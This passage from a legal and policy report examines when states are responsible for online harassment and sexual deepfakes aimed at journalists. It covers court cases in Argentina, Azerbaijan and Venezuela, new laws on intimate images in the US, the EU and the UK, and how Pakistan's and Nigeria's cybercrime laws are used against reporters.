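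Most reposts are closer to approving of harassment than to adopting it as the state's own conduct. A minister who reposts a fake nude of a reporter appears to approve of it, but he has not claimed it as the government's work or taken over the campaign. Adoption would be more plausible if his ministry used the image in its own publicity, or announced that the attacks would continue until the reporter withdrew an article.

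However, the repost was also the minister's own act. If he was acting as an official, Article 4 makes the repost the state's conduct, and nobody has to show that the state adopted the fake. The state is then responsible for showing the image to his followers, but not for making it. A journalist who limits her claim to the repost can prove the repost with a reliable copy of the post, whereas a claim about the whole campaign may need an order or a contract as evidence. The parties would then argue about whether the minister was acting as an official when he reposted the image.

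### Does a president's account speak for the state?

An Argentine judge considered this question in a case about President Javier Milei's account on X. On 1 June 2025, a pro-Milei account called Hombre Gris ("Grey Man") accused the television journalist Paulino Rodrigues of bringing on "a boy with autism" to work against the president. The post named the boy as Ian Moche, a 12-year-old autism activist, and included photographs of him. Two hours later Milei reposted it, adding that Rodrigues was "always on the side of evil". Milei's supporters began to insult Moche and published his address and the name of his school, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Ruling on Milei X post against autistic boy could set precedent*. Moche's family asked a federal court to order Milei to delete the post and not to publish similar ones.

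In July the judge, Alberto Recondo, accepted jurisdiction. The family's lawyer, Andrés Gil Domínguez, said Recondo did so because the account has the grey tick that X reserves for government figures, and the Herald reported that the judge had found Milei's posts to be presidential. Recondo later gave a narrower reason, that the defendant was the president. The prosecutor had relied on the tick, but Recondo noted that his order had not adopted that reasoning.

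In August, Recondo (2025) rejected the claim in *S., M. F. en representación de su hijo c/ PEN Y OTRO*, holding that the account was personal. Milei had opened it in 2015, eight years before he took office. The government's communications office said it had no password for the account, spent no money on it and wrote nothing for it. The presidency has other accounts for official announcements. Recondo also reasoned that a grey tick from a private company could not turn a personal opinion into an act of state.

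Recondo also considered the post's content. He wrote that Milei is president 24 hours a day, but that not everything he does binds the institution. In his view, a message is institutional if it communicates things like government decisions, policies or official acts, while a president's criticism of a journalist, rightly or wrongly made, is a personal opinion.

For support, Recondo cited *Lindke v. Freed*, a 2024 U.S. Supreme Court decision about a city manager who had blocked a critic on Facebook. The Court held that an official's post counts as the state's only if he had authority to speak for the state and claimed to be using it.

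In an earlier American case, a federal appeals court reached the opposite conclusion, ruling in 2019 that Donald Trump could not block critics from his Twitter account because he used it to announce policy and his staff helped to run it. The Supreme Court ended the case in 2021 without deciding the question, because Trump had left office (*Moche, Milei and the scales of Justice*, Buenos Aires Times, 2025). Milei's lawyers cited the Trump litigation in his favour, although Trump had lost in the appeals court. Their facts were better than Trump's if the communications office was right that it plays no part in running Milei's account, though the office is part of the government he leads and so is not an independent source.

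The content-based test is the more troubling part of the ruling for journalists, because governments rarely announce an attack on a reporter as official policy. If criticism of a journalist is personal by nature, a president can single out reporters every day without the state being responsible.

Recondo's approach to reposts also favours officials. He held that reposting something does not automatically mean agreeing with it, and that a court should look at any comment the official added. Milei's comment mentioned only Rodrigues, so Recondo found no attack on the boy. That is a fair reading of the comment, but Recondo gave little weight to the name and photographs that Milei sent to his followers with it. Almost everything Milei shares is a plain repost, with no comment to interpret. Of the posts about Julia Mengolini that he shared, the most useful to her would therefore be the one to which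 he added a remark about payback.

Rodrigues had not sued, and Recondo declined to judge what Milei had said about him. A journalist who was the direct target would not face the argument on which Moche lost, but she would still face the finding that the account was personal. She would also risk having to pay the expenses of the case, as Recondo ordered Moche's mother to do. Gil Domínguez said he would appeal.

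The account's status also matters in the criminal investigation into $LIBRA, a cryptocurrency that Milei promoted there and that soon collapsed. In September 2026, an appeals court in that case refused to hear four investors who wanted to be reinstated as complainants (Alconada Mon, 2026, *Caso $LIBRA*).

A national judge's view of what counts as official does not bind an international court, which applies its own rules. Argentina accepts the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which treated hostile speeches by Venezuelan officials as official because the officials had used their position and the means the state gave them. Milei could argue that the state did not give him his personal X account, but many people pay attention to it because of his office.

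### How Azerbaijan lost a case without proof that its agents were involved

The duty to protect matters most when a journalist suspects the state but cannot prove it. Khadija Ismayilova, an Azerbaijani reporter who had investigated the business interests of the president's family, was in this position. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Khadija Ismayilova v. Azerbaijan* (2019) describes what happened to her.

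On 7 March 2012 she received a letter containing six images of her having sex with her boyfriend, taken by a camera hidden in her bedroom. The message read: "Whore, refrain from what you are doing, otherwise you will be shamed!" She announced that she would keep working. A week later, a video from the same camera appeared on a website whose name imitated that of an opposition party. In 2013 another site published two more videos. One was genuine, and the other showed a woman made to look like her, for the same purpose a deepfake would serve now.

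Ismayilova and her friends found more cameras in the flat, along with a second telephone line and data wires. She traced the engineer responsible for the building, who worked for a state-owned telephone company. By her account, he said in front of two investigators that his supervisor had told him to install the line on a Saturday in July 2011, and that an unknown man at the flat had asked him to leave fifteen extra metres of wire. She said one of the investigators wrote this down, then tore up the page and wrote a new record that left it out. The government told the Court that it had agreed to question the engineer, but produced no record of his answers.

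This evidence is suggestive, but the state's ownership of the telephone company doesn't show who gave the supervisor the order. The Court considered her case against state agents strong but held that it did not meet the required standard, which Inside Privacy's *European Court of Human Rights Finds Violation of Journalist’s Privacy* gives as proof "beyond reasonable doubt".

The Court still ruled unanimously against Azerbaijan. Its *Information Note on the Court’s case-law 225* (2019) summarises the reasoning. Ismayilova was known for her journalism, and it was hard to see any other motive for the threat. Only an effective investigation could have ruled that motive out. The authorities had not properly followed up obvious leads, including the engineer, the sender of the letter, and the people who ran the websites and uploaded the videos. That failure breached her right to private life. It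 also breached her freedom of expression, because the attack was apparently a response to her reporting.

When she complained about the investigation, prosecutors published a report that accused her of spreading false information and named her boyfriend, relatives, friends and colleagues. The Court found that this was a separate breach of her privacy.

The same reasoning should apply to a sexual deepfake, although the Court was dealing with real footage. Police could follow similar leads by asking the platform who opened the account that first posted the fake, and asking an AI company whether it can tell from its logs who made it. If they did neither, the reporter could complain about that without proving that a ministry was behind the account.

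But the judgment gives governments an incentive to investigate badly. If state agents did install the cameras, a proper investigation might have proved it. By investigating badly, Azerbaijan avoided a finding that its agents were involved, though it still had to pay 15,000 euros in damages. The Court does not enforce its own judgments; a committee of the member states' governments supervises compliance.

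Winning in court has not made Ismayilova safe either. In 2020 the Court ruled against Azerbaijan again, because its courts had not protected her from a newspaper's attack on her private life (*Khadija Ismayilova v. Azerbaijan (No. 3)*). The Committee to Protect Journalists (2026) reported that by January 2026 she was under a travel ban linked to a new criminal case against her current outlet.

### When officials' words put journalists in danger

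The two Venezuelan judgments deal with officials who put journalists in more danger without telling anyone to attack them. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ríos et al. v. Venezuela* (2009) concerned twenty people who worked for the television station RCTV. Between 2001 and 2004, senior officials, including President Hugo Chávez, called the station or its owners "fascists", an enemy of the people and part of a terrorist plan. During the same period, crowds threatened RCTV's reporters and stopped them from working. In June 2004, attackers shot at the station's building and set fire to one of its trucks to force the doors.

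The journalists' lawyers argued that the violence was a natural consequence of the speeches, and that attacks often followed within days. The Court did not accept that the speeches had ordered, authorised or instigated the attacks. There was no proof that any of the attackers, including those who wore pro-government symbols, had claimed official support. The lawyers also pointed to the Bolivarian Circles, groups of government supporters, but gave no evidence of how the state funded or directed them. The Court wrote that being a "follower" or "partisan" of a government does not make a person's acts attributable to the state.

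Venezuela was nevertheless responsible for failing to protect the journalists. The Court found that the authorities knew of the danger, because journalists had filed complaints and the Court itself had been ordering protection since November 2002. Top officials kept linking the station to terrorism and the 2002 coup in speeches, which some of their supporters could take as encouragement. Venezuela also could not show that its leaders had firmly condemned the attacks. The Court concluded that some of the speeches were incompatible with the state's duty to prevent harm.

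On the same day, the Court decided a similar case about workers at another station, Globovisión. It again found that officials' statements and inadequate investigations had breached the state's duties, according to *Perozo y otros*, a summary by the human-rights law organisation CEJIL.

To show that a president incited a campaign of online harassment, a journalist needs evidence that his words led people to attack her. Under the Ríos reasoning, it may be enough to show that he knew she was in danger and kept using language that his followers could take as approval. A surge of abuse after each of his posts would help show that he knew of the danger.

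A court might require less of a state when journalists face humiliation online than when they face crowds, stones and gunfire, as the Venezuelan journalists did. The duty also applies only to a "real and immediate risk" that the authorities could foresee, so a first hostile remark about a reporter whom nobody has threatened would probably not breach it.

CEJIL's *Ríos y otros* records that the Court rejected the lawyers' claim that Venezuela had also breached the regional treaty on violence against women. The lawyers had not shown that the attackers chose the women because of their sex. A sexual deepfake would make that link easier to show, since the abuse itself is sexual.

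### The rules applied to the four grades

The table shows how both kinds of responsibility apply to each of Nyst and Monaco's four grades of state involvement, assuming the journalist can prove the facts for that grade.

| Grade | Is the harassment the state's own conduct? | Has the state failed to protect her? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executed | Yes, if state staff acted in an official capacity (Article 4). Outsiders count if the state instructed or controlled them (Article 8) | Yes, if the authorities also failed to investigate |
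| Directed or coordinated | Yes, for the posts that the instructions covered (Article 8). Payment and general guidance are probably not enough | Yes, if officials knew of the danger and did not act, or nobody investigated properly |
| Incited | The official's signal may be (Article 4). The supporters' fakes usually are not | Often, if the official's words added to a danger the authorities knew about, as in Ríos |
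| Endorsed afterwards | Usually not, because approval is not adoption (Article 11). An official's repost may be state conduct in itself (Article 4) | Possibly, if the approval exposed her to further attacks or the police did not investigate |

The duty to investigate also applies when the state had no part in the harassment. Even when a private individual made the fake, the state may be responsible if the police ignore serious threats that follow.

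In the invented case of the press officer who wrote "She's at it again" to forty influencers, her message would probably count as the state's conduct because she sent it as part of her job. The fake nude that followed would not, unless those words amounted to an instruction because of earlier attacks. If the reporter complained, the police would have to look for the group chat. If they refused, the state could be responsible even if nobody ever leaked the chat.

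Mengolini would find it harder than Ismayilova to show that the state had failed to investigate, because an Argentine court gave her police protection and a judge has indicted three people for threatening her. Her stronger argument would be that the president kept sharing attacks on her while she was receiving death threats, which is closer to Ríos. She would first have to answer the argument that his account is personal.

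Rana Ayyub cannot take a case to either regional court, because India belongs to neither system. India has joined the main UN treaty on civil and political rights but does not accept individual complaints under it. UN experts can criticise the government, as they did in her case, but they cannot order it to pay her or to investigate.

### Could a duty to protect become a reason to censor?

One objection is that a broad duty would encourage states to police speech. A government that must prevent online abuse has a reason to monitor accounts, identify anonymous users and order platforms to delete posts. It could then use the same powers against its critics, including journalists. Officials also have freedom of expression. In Ríos, the Inter-American Commission, which brought the case, considered most of the officials' remarks about RCTV to be legitimate opinion, however offensive. Milei made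 a similar argument in the Moche case, describing the family's request as an attempt at prior censorship.

In Ismayilova and RCTV, the courts faulted the states for poor investigations, for publishing private details about a victim, and for hostile statements by their own officials. A state can correct all of these failings without deleting any posts by members of the public.

Two decisions of Argentina's Supreme Court in September 2026 show how a court can separate investigation from censorship. In one, the court overturned an order barring an Instagram influencer and her followers from disparaging another influencer, which it considered imprecise (Cappiello, 2026, *La Corte Suprema intervino en una guerra de influencers*). Six days earlier, it had ordered Instagram and Facebook to identify the owners of anonymous accounts that had denounced a student (Cappiello, 2026, *La Corte ordenó a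 Instagram y Facebook identificar a los dueños*). People remained free to post, but they might be held responsible for it afterwards.

This does not fully answer the objection, because identifying people can also silence them. The anonymous accounts had called the student "machista" (sexist) and "manipulative", which is far milder than a death threat or a fake nude. If courts will unmask people for such insults, an official could use the same procedure to find out who runs an account that criticises him. Limiting the procedure to threats, sexual fakes and similarly serious abuse would reduce that risk and still give the police a way to find the people who attacked a reporter.

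## Which laws can a targeted reporter use, and do they work?

Laws on sexual images are easier for a reporter to use than the rules on state responsibility, because a reporter who wants a fake nude removed, or its maker prosecuted, does not have to show that a government was involved. Most of the sexual-image laws are new, and they differ in who must act.

| Law | What it covers | Who must act, and how fast | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
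| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal part | Publishing a realistic sexual fake, or threatening to | Federal prosecutors, with no deadline | For fakes of adults, 2 years in prison, or 18 months for a threat | In force since May 2025 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal part | Intimate images posted without consent | Platforms, within 48 hours of a valid request | $53,088 per violation | Enforced since 19 May 2026 |
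| EU Directive 2024/1385 | Sharing real or faked intimate images, cyberstalking and cyberharassment | Member states, which must create the crimes | Set nationally, but at least one year for sexual fakes | National laws due by 14 June 2027 |
| EU ban in the AI Act | Supplying or using AI that makes realistic sexual material without consent | AI companies, some users and national regulators | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
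| Sharing offence, England and Wales | Sharing real or faked intimate images without consent | Police and prosecutors, with no deadline | 2 years in prison for the more serious forms | In force since January 2024 |
| Creation offence, England and Wales | Making a fake intimate image of an adult, or asking for one | Police and prosecutors, with no deadline | 6 months in prison and an unlimited fine | In force since February 2026 |

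### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The Act, as printed in the Congressional Record (2025), makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult online without their consent. Prosecutors must also show that the person had not voluntarily exposed in public what the image depicts, that what it depicts is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm, including psychological or reputational harm.

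A digital forgery is an intimate image, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. A deliberately crude fake may therefore fall outside the crime, and so might one with a large "made with AI" banner, a precaution that Indian creators of political fakes take against defamation claims.

The Take It Down Act punishes publishing a realistic fake nude or threatening to publish one. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a critique on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, says creating the image is also part of the crime, but the Act's text contains no such offence. An official who reposts such an image arguably publishes it, though a court would have to decide that.

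Under the removal rules, the person in the image sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image, gives her contact details and states a good-faith belief that she did not consent to it. She does not have to prove harm. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The law's text does not limit requests to Americans, so a reporter in Buenos Aires or Mumbai could apparently send one to X or Instagram.

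The reporter has to find the image first, which is difficult if trolls send the link only to people who ask for it, as Julia Mengolini says they did. A new fake made from the same photograph is not an identical copy, so she has to make a new request. The Act excludes email but does not mention private chats, and an encrypted service such as WhatsApp has no access to what its users forward. The Act would probably have done little about the copies of the Ayyub video that reached her family's phones.

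The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal rules. In May 2026 the FTC (2026) opened a complaints website and wrote to remind 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the 48-hour deadline. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains that a victim whose image is still up after that can report the platform on the website. The agency can seek $53,088 for each violation, according to its *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). It also warned 12 companies offering nudification tools that they appeared to have no removal procedure.

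These letters threaten penalties without imposing any, and they do not show how often platforms meet the deadline. The government has gone further against specialist sites, seizing some that carried deepfake nudes, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by NCOSE, an American campaign group that lobbied for the law, names the seized sites as CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com.

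*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, received 15 years in September 2026. His sentence is a poor guide to what a reporter's harasser would face, because the Act allows at most two years for publishing a fake of an adult, and Strahler had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. He had admitted to local police that he sent the material, so nobody had to unmask an anonymous account.

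WSGR Data Advisor's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Up to President Trump's Desk* (2025) notes that victims cannot sue under the Act. Only federal prosecutors can bring charges, and only the FTC can penalise a platform for ignoring a removal request. An American reporter attacked by the government's supporters would therefore depend on that same government to enforce the Act. NCOSE is campaigning for the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who distribute AI-made sexual images of them. It was still a bill in mid-2026.

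### The European directive and the ban on nudification tools

Directive 2024/1385 requires EU member states to criminalise certain acts, but a reporter has to rely on the laws each state passes. The Council of Europe's summary, *Directive (EU) 2024/1385*, lists non-consensual sharing of intimate images, cyberstalking and cyberharassment among the offences. States must punish anyone who makes a sexually explicit fake and then makes it accessible to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. A fake shared only in a small private chat may not count as accessible to the public.

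Unlike the American Act, the directive mentions the press. Member states must let judges treat targeting a victim because she is a journalist as an aggravating circumstance. They have until 14 June 2027 to comply, according to *Deepfake laws around the world*, an index kept by the voice-AI company Resemble AI. Until then, a reporter's protection depends on her country's existing laws.

The EU has also banned some of the tools. An amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bars companies from supplying systems intended to make realistic sexual material of identifiable people without their consent. It also bars them from supplying general image generators that can predictably be made to produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the provisions and gives the maximum fine for a large company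 as €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher.

For small companies the lower figure applies, so a nudification business with a turnover of €1 million would risk a fine of at most €70,000. Such a business might treat the fine as a cost of trading, and regulators might not be able to find it.

People who use AI to make this material also break the ban, but the AI Act's definition of a user excludes personal, non-professional activity. The ban would cover a marketing firm that a ministry pays to attack a reporter. A party volunteer who makes a fake nude at home may be exempt, though he could still face criminal charges under national law.

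The ban defines realism more usefully than the American Act does. The recitals (explanatory notes) in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that the face, voice or body must be credible, however absurd the scene. The ban would therefore cover a realistic fake of a reporter in bed with a dragon, but not a cartoon of her. The recitals also exclude partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, such as most pictures in a bikini.

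Proving a lack of consent may be difficult. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, the researcher Silvia Semenzin argues that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove that the person shown in it agreed. The regulation partly does this, since services designed for sexual images are expected to collect evidence of consent. Draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

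Neither the ban nor the EU's rules for platforms set a fixed deadline for removing an image. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) criticize this, among other things, in *Targeted and Ignored*. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, while 22 had pages that put their portrait or biography next to a link to a nudification tool, where there may not yet be a fake image to remove.

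Shultz and colleagues also point out that the EU's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small sites, often abroad. Seizing a site's domain does not fully solve this, because search engines still listed results for 26 members from sites that no longer existed. The researchers want those results deleted automatically.

Bans on tools can also fail in court if legislators draft them too broadly. In July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for the company but thinks the law is unconstitutionally broad.

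### Narinder Kaur's complaint

Narinder Kaur, a British broadcaster who often comments on immigration and crime, found pornographic deepfakes of herself on X in November 2025. Someone had made them by using a nudification app on ordinary pictures from her Instagram account. Over the following months, people tagged her in messages containing at least 20 more fake images and videos. Nobody has alleged any link to a government.

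Kaur reported every image to the police, and officers visited her many times. By October 2026 they had not identified any of the people responsible, according to Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Utterly Degraded'* (2026), which draws on a Daily Mail report. Kaur says her abusers use fake accounts and often delete them after she reports them.

The law was not the main obstacle, because sharing a fake intimate image without consent was already a crime when the first one appeared. Making one became a crime only in February 2026, so whoever made the November images could be prosecuted for sharing them but probably not for creating them. The newer offence also covers asking someone else to make such an image, so it could apply to an organiser who asks followers to make the images.

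The police would normally have to get the account holder's details from X, match them to a person and show that this person was using the account at the time. Each deletion leaves less evidence. Platforms may keep some records after an account is deleted, but not indefinitely, so a slow request can fail even if officers take the complaint seriously.

Police can sometimes identify a suspect. In the autumn of 2026, British police warned the former minister Nadine Dorries about explicit fake videos of her, and later arrested a 36-year-old man. Tech Times UK reports that police seized devices holding thousands of computer-generated images and videos of at least three other women politicians and several celebrities. One man with a large collection may be easier to trace than twenty people who each post once, but we don't know how many people are responsible for the images of Kaur.

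Removing such images may help Kaur more than prosecution. Shultz and colleagues write that newly enacted British rules, like the American ones, require platforms to remove them within 48 hours. But the deadline runs separately for each image, and Kaur has had to find and report more than twenty. She believes speaking out has made her more of a target.

### What happens when women go to the police

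Kaur's experience resembles that of many women in the UN Women survey. A quarter of the women had reported online violence to the police, and 10 per cent of those said charges had been brought. That is 2.5 per cent of the women, or about 16 people if all 641 answered the question.

| Of the women who went to the police | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Said charges were brought | 10% |
| Met reluctance or refusal to investigate | 27% |
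| Felt that officers blamed them | 24% |
| Felt that officers made them responsible for protecting themselves | 24% |

Some officers blamed women for the abuse, for example by asking what they had said or done to trigger it. Women who felt responsible for their own protection had been made to feel that they should leave social media, avoid controversial subjects, take a less visible role or stop work for a time. If a reporter did these things, her attackers would get what they want.

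An activist in France told Posetti and colleagues that she had compiled evidence of a far-right campaign against her and filed a complaint. She said the authorities dismissed it without investigating, even though a government minister had also reported the campaign to the prosecutor.

The 10 per cent may understate how many cases will eventually lead to charges, because some investigations were probably still open, and it is not a conviction rate. Some of the abuse may not have been a crime where the woman lived. As with the survey's other results, there are no separate figures for deepfakes, and none for journalists' experiences with the police.

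Women journalists seem more willing to seek help than they were in 2020. In 2025, 22.4 per cent said they had gone to the police, up from 11 per cent in 2020. The share who had taken legal action against an attacker, a platform or an employer rose from 8 to 13.6 per cent. These increases could be due to more abuse, greater awareness of the law, or the larger number of activists in the 2025 sample.

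The survey closed in November 2025, before Britain's creation offence, the FTC's enforcement and the EU ban took effect, so it cannot show whether the newest laws work. Its results do suggest that criminalising more conduct will not help much if police remain reluctant to investigate.

### Attacks that fall outside these laws

Before the sexual images appeared, people had made fakes showing Kaur being deported. Those were humiliating and probably racist, but laws on intimate images don't cover them or most other material people use against reporters.

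| Attack | Why laws on sexual images do not apply | What she could try instead | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fake of her kissing her brother | It shows no nudity or sexual act | Defamation or privacy law | The maker calls it a joke and is anonymous |
| A picture of her as a pig | It is not sexual | Harassment law, if one person keeps doing it | Courts protect satire, including cruel satire |
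| A picture of her as a jihadist | It is not sexual | Defamation law | She may have to show that viewers took it as a factual claim |
| Her cloned voice reading false news | It is audio, and not sexual | Defamation, data-protection or fraud law | The recording spreads long before a court decides |
| Thousands of insults | There is no image | Harassment law | Each person may have posted only once or twice |

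A cloned voice in a sexual recording is a partial exception. The EU ban includes audio, whereas the American Act applies only to images.

Harassment laws usually require one person to act repeatedly, so they work better against a stalker than against a crowd like the one that attacked Ceyda Karan in Turkey. The EU directive covers crowds by requiring member states to punish people who join others in publicly threatening or insulting someone online, when this is likely to cause the target serious psychological harm. A prosecutor would still have to identify the participants and show that they acted together, which raises the same difficulty as telling coordinated accounts from loyal fans.

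Jarovsky notes that since 2 December 2026, companies whose image, audio and text generators were already on the EU market have also had to mark the output in a form that software can detect. This covers the pig and the cloned voice as well as sexual fakes, but a mark does not oblige anyone to remove a post.

Broader laws, such as those that make it a crime to spread "false information", might close more of these gaps by covering fake quotations, but some governments also use them to prosecute reporters. Keeping criminal laws on fakes narrow is therefore reasonable, even though it leaves many targets without a quick remedy.

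### Could officials use removal requests against reporters?

Removal rules that help a reporter can also be used to suppress her work. Suppose she publishes a leaked video of a minister in bed with a lobbyist whose company later wins a contract. The American Act's criminal offence does not apply to matters of public concern, but its removal rules have no such exception. The minister could request the video's removal, stating that he did not consent to publication, and the request might be valid.

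A false request could also get a post removed. Someone could claim that an ordinary news clip contains an intimate image, and the platform would have 48 hours to check. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. If a platform thinks a request has a 5 per cent chance of being valid, ignoring it carries an expected penalty of up to about $2,650 (5 per cent of $53,088), while removing the post carries no penalty under the Act. The real risk is smaller because the FTC will not pursue every case, but the platform still has an incentive to remove the post.

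Cole notes that free-speech advocates fear misuse and censorship for this reason. Political control of enforcement adds to the worry. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* describes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as aligned with President Trump's "online censorship agenda". Trump told Congress in March 2025, perhaps jokingly, that he would use the law too. The critique appeared almost a year before the FTC could enforce removals, so its warnings are predictions based on the law's text, not evidence of abuse.

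Critics often compare the Act with American copyright law, which has safeguards that the Act lacks. People who knowingly send false copyright notices can be liable for damages. Someone whose post has been removed can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the post after about two weeks unless the complainant sues. Applying the counter-notice rule to sexual images would be a mistake, because a victim would have to sue an anonymous attacker to keep a fake nude offline.

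The EU's Digital Services Act offers a better model. Platforms must tell users why they removed their posts. All but the smallest platforms must also offer a way to appeal, and must stop processing notices from people who repeatedly send clearly unfounded ones. The EU has no 48-hour deadline, but legislators could combine one with these safeguards. Platforms could remove the image first and have a person review any appeal quickly, with an exception for matters of public concern. A penalty for knowingly false requests would deter some abuse, but it should not frighten genuine victims who make a mistake on the form.

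## How are cybercrime laws turned against journalists?

A cybercrime law may cover hacking and intimate images, but also "false information" or online insult, so the same law can protect a reporter and be used to prosecute her. Pakistan's Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA), for example, has made it a crime since 2016 to put someone's face on a sexually explicit picture or video and publish the result. Section 26A, which parliament added in January 2025, punishes "false and fake information", and officials have used it against journalists.

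The danger to journalists depends on a law's procedures as well as on how vague its wording is. In Pakistan, officials can file complaints, police can arrest someone before a court has considered the complaint, and someone other than a judge can have a post removed.

### Pakistan's "false information" offence

The stated purpose of Pakistan's *The Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act, 2016* (2016), given in its preamble, is to prevent "unauthorized acts with respect to information systems", such as hacking. Section 26A, added by the *Prevention of Electronic Crimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* (Gazette of Pakistan, 2025), also covers speech. It applies to anyone who intentionally spreads information that they know, or have "reason to believe", is false and likely to create "a sense of fear, panic or disorder or unrest" among the public. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine of two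 million rupees (about $7,000), or both.

A reporter can commit this offence without lying. Suppose two doctors tell her that patients died because their hospital ran out of oxygen. She publishes the story, and the health ministry denies it. If she leaves it online, a prosecutor could argue that the denial gave her reason to believe the story was false. The prosecutor could easily show that it was likely to cause fear, because such a story is frightening even if it is true.

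The ministry could make the complaint itself. PECA accepts complaints from any person with "substantial reasons to believe" that someone has committed an offence, and the 2025 Act defines "person" to include public bodies. The complaint goes to the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA), whose head the government appoints. The 2025 Act also allows officers to arrest a suspect under section 26A without a warrant, and allows a court to refuse bail.

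Under a separate procedure for removing posts, anyone "aggrieved by fake and false information" can apply to a new Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority, which has 24 hours to decide whether to order the post removed or blocked. The government appoints six of the authority's nine members, and the other three sit on it because of the offices they hold, including the top civil servant at the interior ministry. The government can also give the authority binding instructions on policy. In urgent cases the chairperson alone can order a post blocked, but the other members must approve the order within 48 hours.

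As well as acting on content that may cause panic, the Authority can order platforms to remove "aspersions", meaning false and harmful information that damages a reputation. The Act specifically mentions aspersions against judges, the armed forces and members of parliament.

A reporter can appeal to a tribunal, whose three members the government also appoints, and then to the Supreme Court. The Authority can have material blocked for thirty days and extend the block by up to thirty more. The tribunal has ninety days to decide, so if it took all of them, it would rule after such a block had ended, when the story would probably be old news.

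### How many journalists face PECA cases?

In August 2025, the cybercrime agency arrested the journalist Khalid Jamil at his home in Islamabad for allegedly spreading "anti-state narratives" and false information, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Pakistan*. Officials stopped another journalist, Sohrab Barkat, from travelling to a UN conference, and he later faced a PECA charge, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Pakistan 2025*. *Regulatory Repression of Freedom of Expression* (Rehmat and Khattak, 2026) lists more cases, including one against a journalist who had criticised local government online and one that targeted four women reporters in a press club's WhatsApp group.

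Rehmat and Khattak wrote their report for Freedom Network, a Pakistani press-freedom monitor. The monitor has published several counts, which are easy to confuse with those from officials and other organisations.

| Count | Period | Whom and what it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 legal cases | Published in October 2025 | 30 journalists; 22 cases under PECA and 14 under the Penal Code |
| 58 legal cases | April 2025 to March 2026 | Journalists; mostly PECA |
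| 13 legal actions and 32 threats of legal action | October 2025 to August 2026 | Journalists; PECA and other laws |
| 187 "fake news" cases | Announced in April 2026 | Anyone accused under the amended law |
| 689 cases | January to August 2025 | Anyone accused of any PECA offence |

Rehmat and Khattak describe all 36 cases in the first row as PECA proceedings, but Freedom Network's *From Bad To Worse* gives the split shown in the table. The interior minister's figure of 187 cases, reported to parliament, is the closest measure of how often the false-information offence is used, but nobody has published how many of the accused were journalists. Human Rights Watch's figure of 689 cases must include many ordinary cybercrimes.

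Arab News' *Pakistani journalists faced at least 125 incidents of ‘violations’ in past year* (2026) also reports the 58 cases, but they are hard to compare with the 13 legal actions in the next row. The two periods overlap by six months, and the later count separates legal action from threats of it, which the earlier one may not have done. The apparent fall is therefore not good evidence that prosecutions have become rarer. Monthly figures also vary. Freedom Network's *Legal & Digital Threats Continue To Chase Journalists Across Pakistan* (2026) found eleven incidents in July, six of which involved PECA or the cybercrime agency, while Journalism Pakistan's *State actors cited in four of five media threat cases* (2026) reports only five incidents in October.

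Freedom Network's latest annual report on impunity describes a typical PECA case against a journalist (IANS, *Pakistan remains 'deeply hostile' to journalism, media professionals*, 2026). Somebody complains, the agency sends a notice or opens an inquiry, and the journalist has to appear. A formal police report, arrest and bail follow. The case usually ends in relief from a court or an apology, or remains unresolved, rather than ending in a conviction. Even if the accusation is groundless, the journalist has to pay for lawyers and travel and may spend some nights in a cell.

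Victims or their families blamed officials in nearly two-thirds of the incidents in that report. Freedom Network says in its other annual report that it cannot independently verify such accusations. They are easier to check in legal cases than in anonymous online attacks, because a state agency's name is on the summons. According to Arab News, Pakistan's government rejects claims that it intimidates journalists.

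### Nigeria's narrower wording

Nigeria has tried to make its law less vague. Section 24 of the Cybercrimes Act of 2015 made it a crime to send messages one knew to be false in order to cause, among other things, "annoyance", "insult", "ill will" or "needless anxiety". These terms were broad, since almost any exposé annoys someone. In 2022 the court of the West African regional bloc ECOWAS ordered Nigeria to amend the section, in a case brought by the Nigerian campaign group SERAP.

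The National Assembly of Nigeria's *Cybercrimes (Prohibition, Prevention, etc) (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2024) gives its purpose as inserting words that were "inadvertently omitted" from the original. It also limited the cyberstalking offence to pornographic messages and those likely to threaten life or public order, according to Mondaq's *The National Assembly Amends the Cybercrimes (Prohibition, Prevention, etc) Act*.

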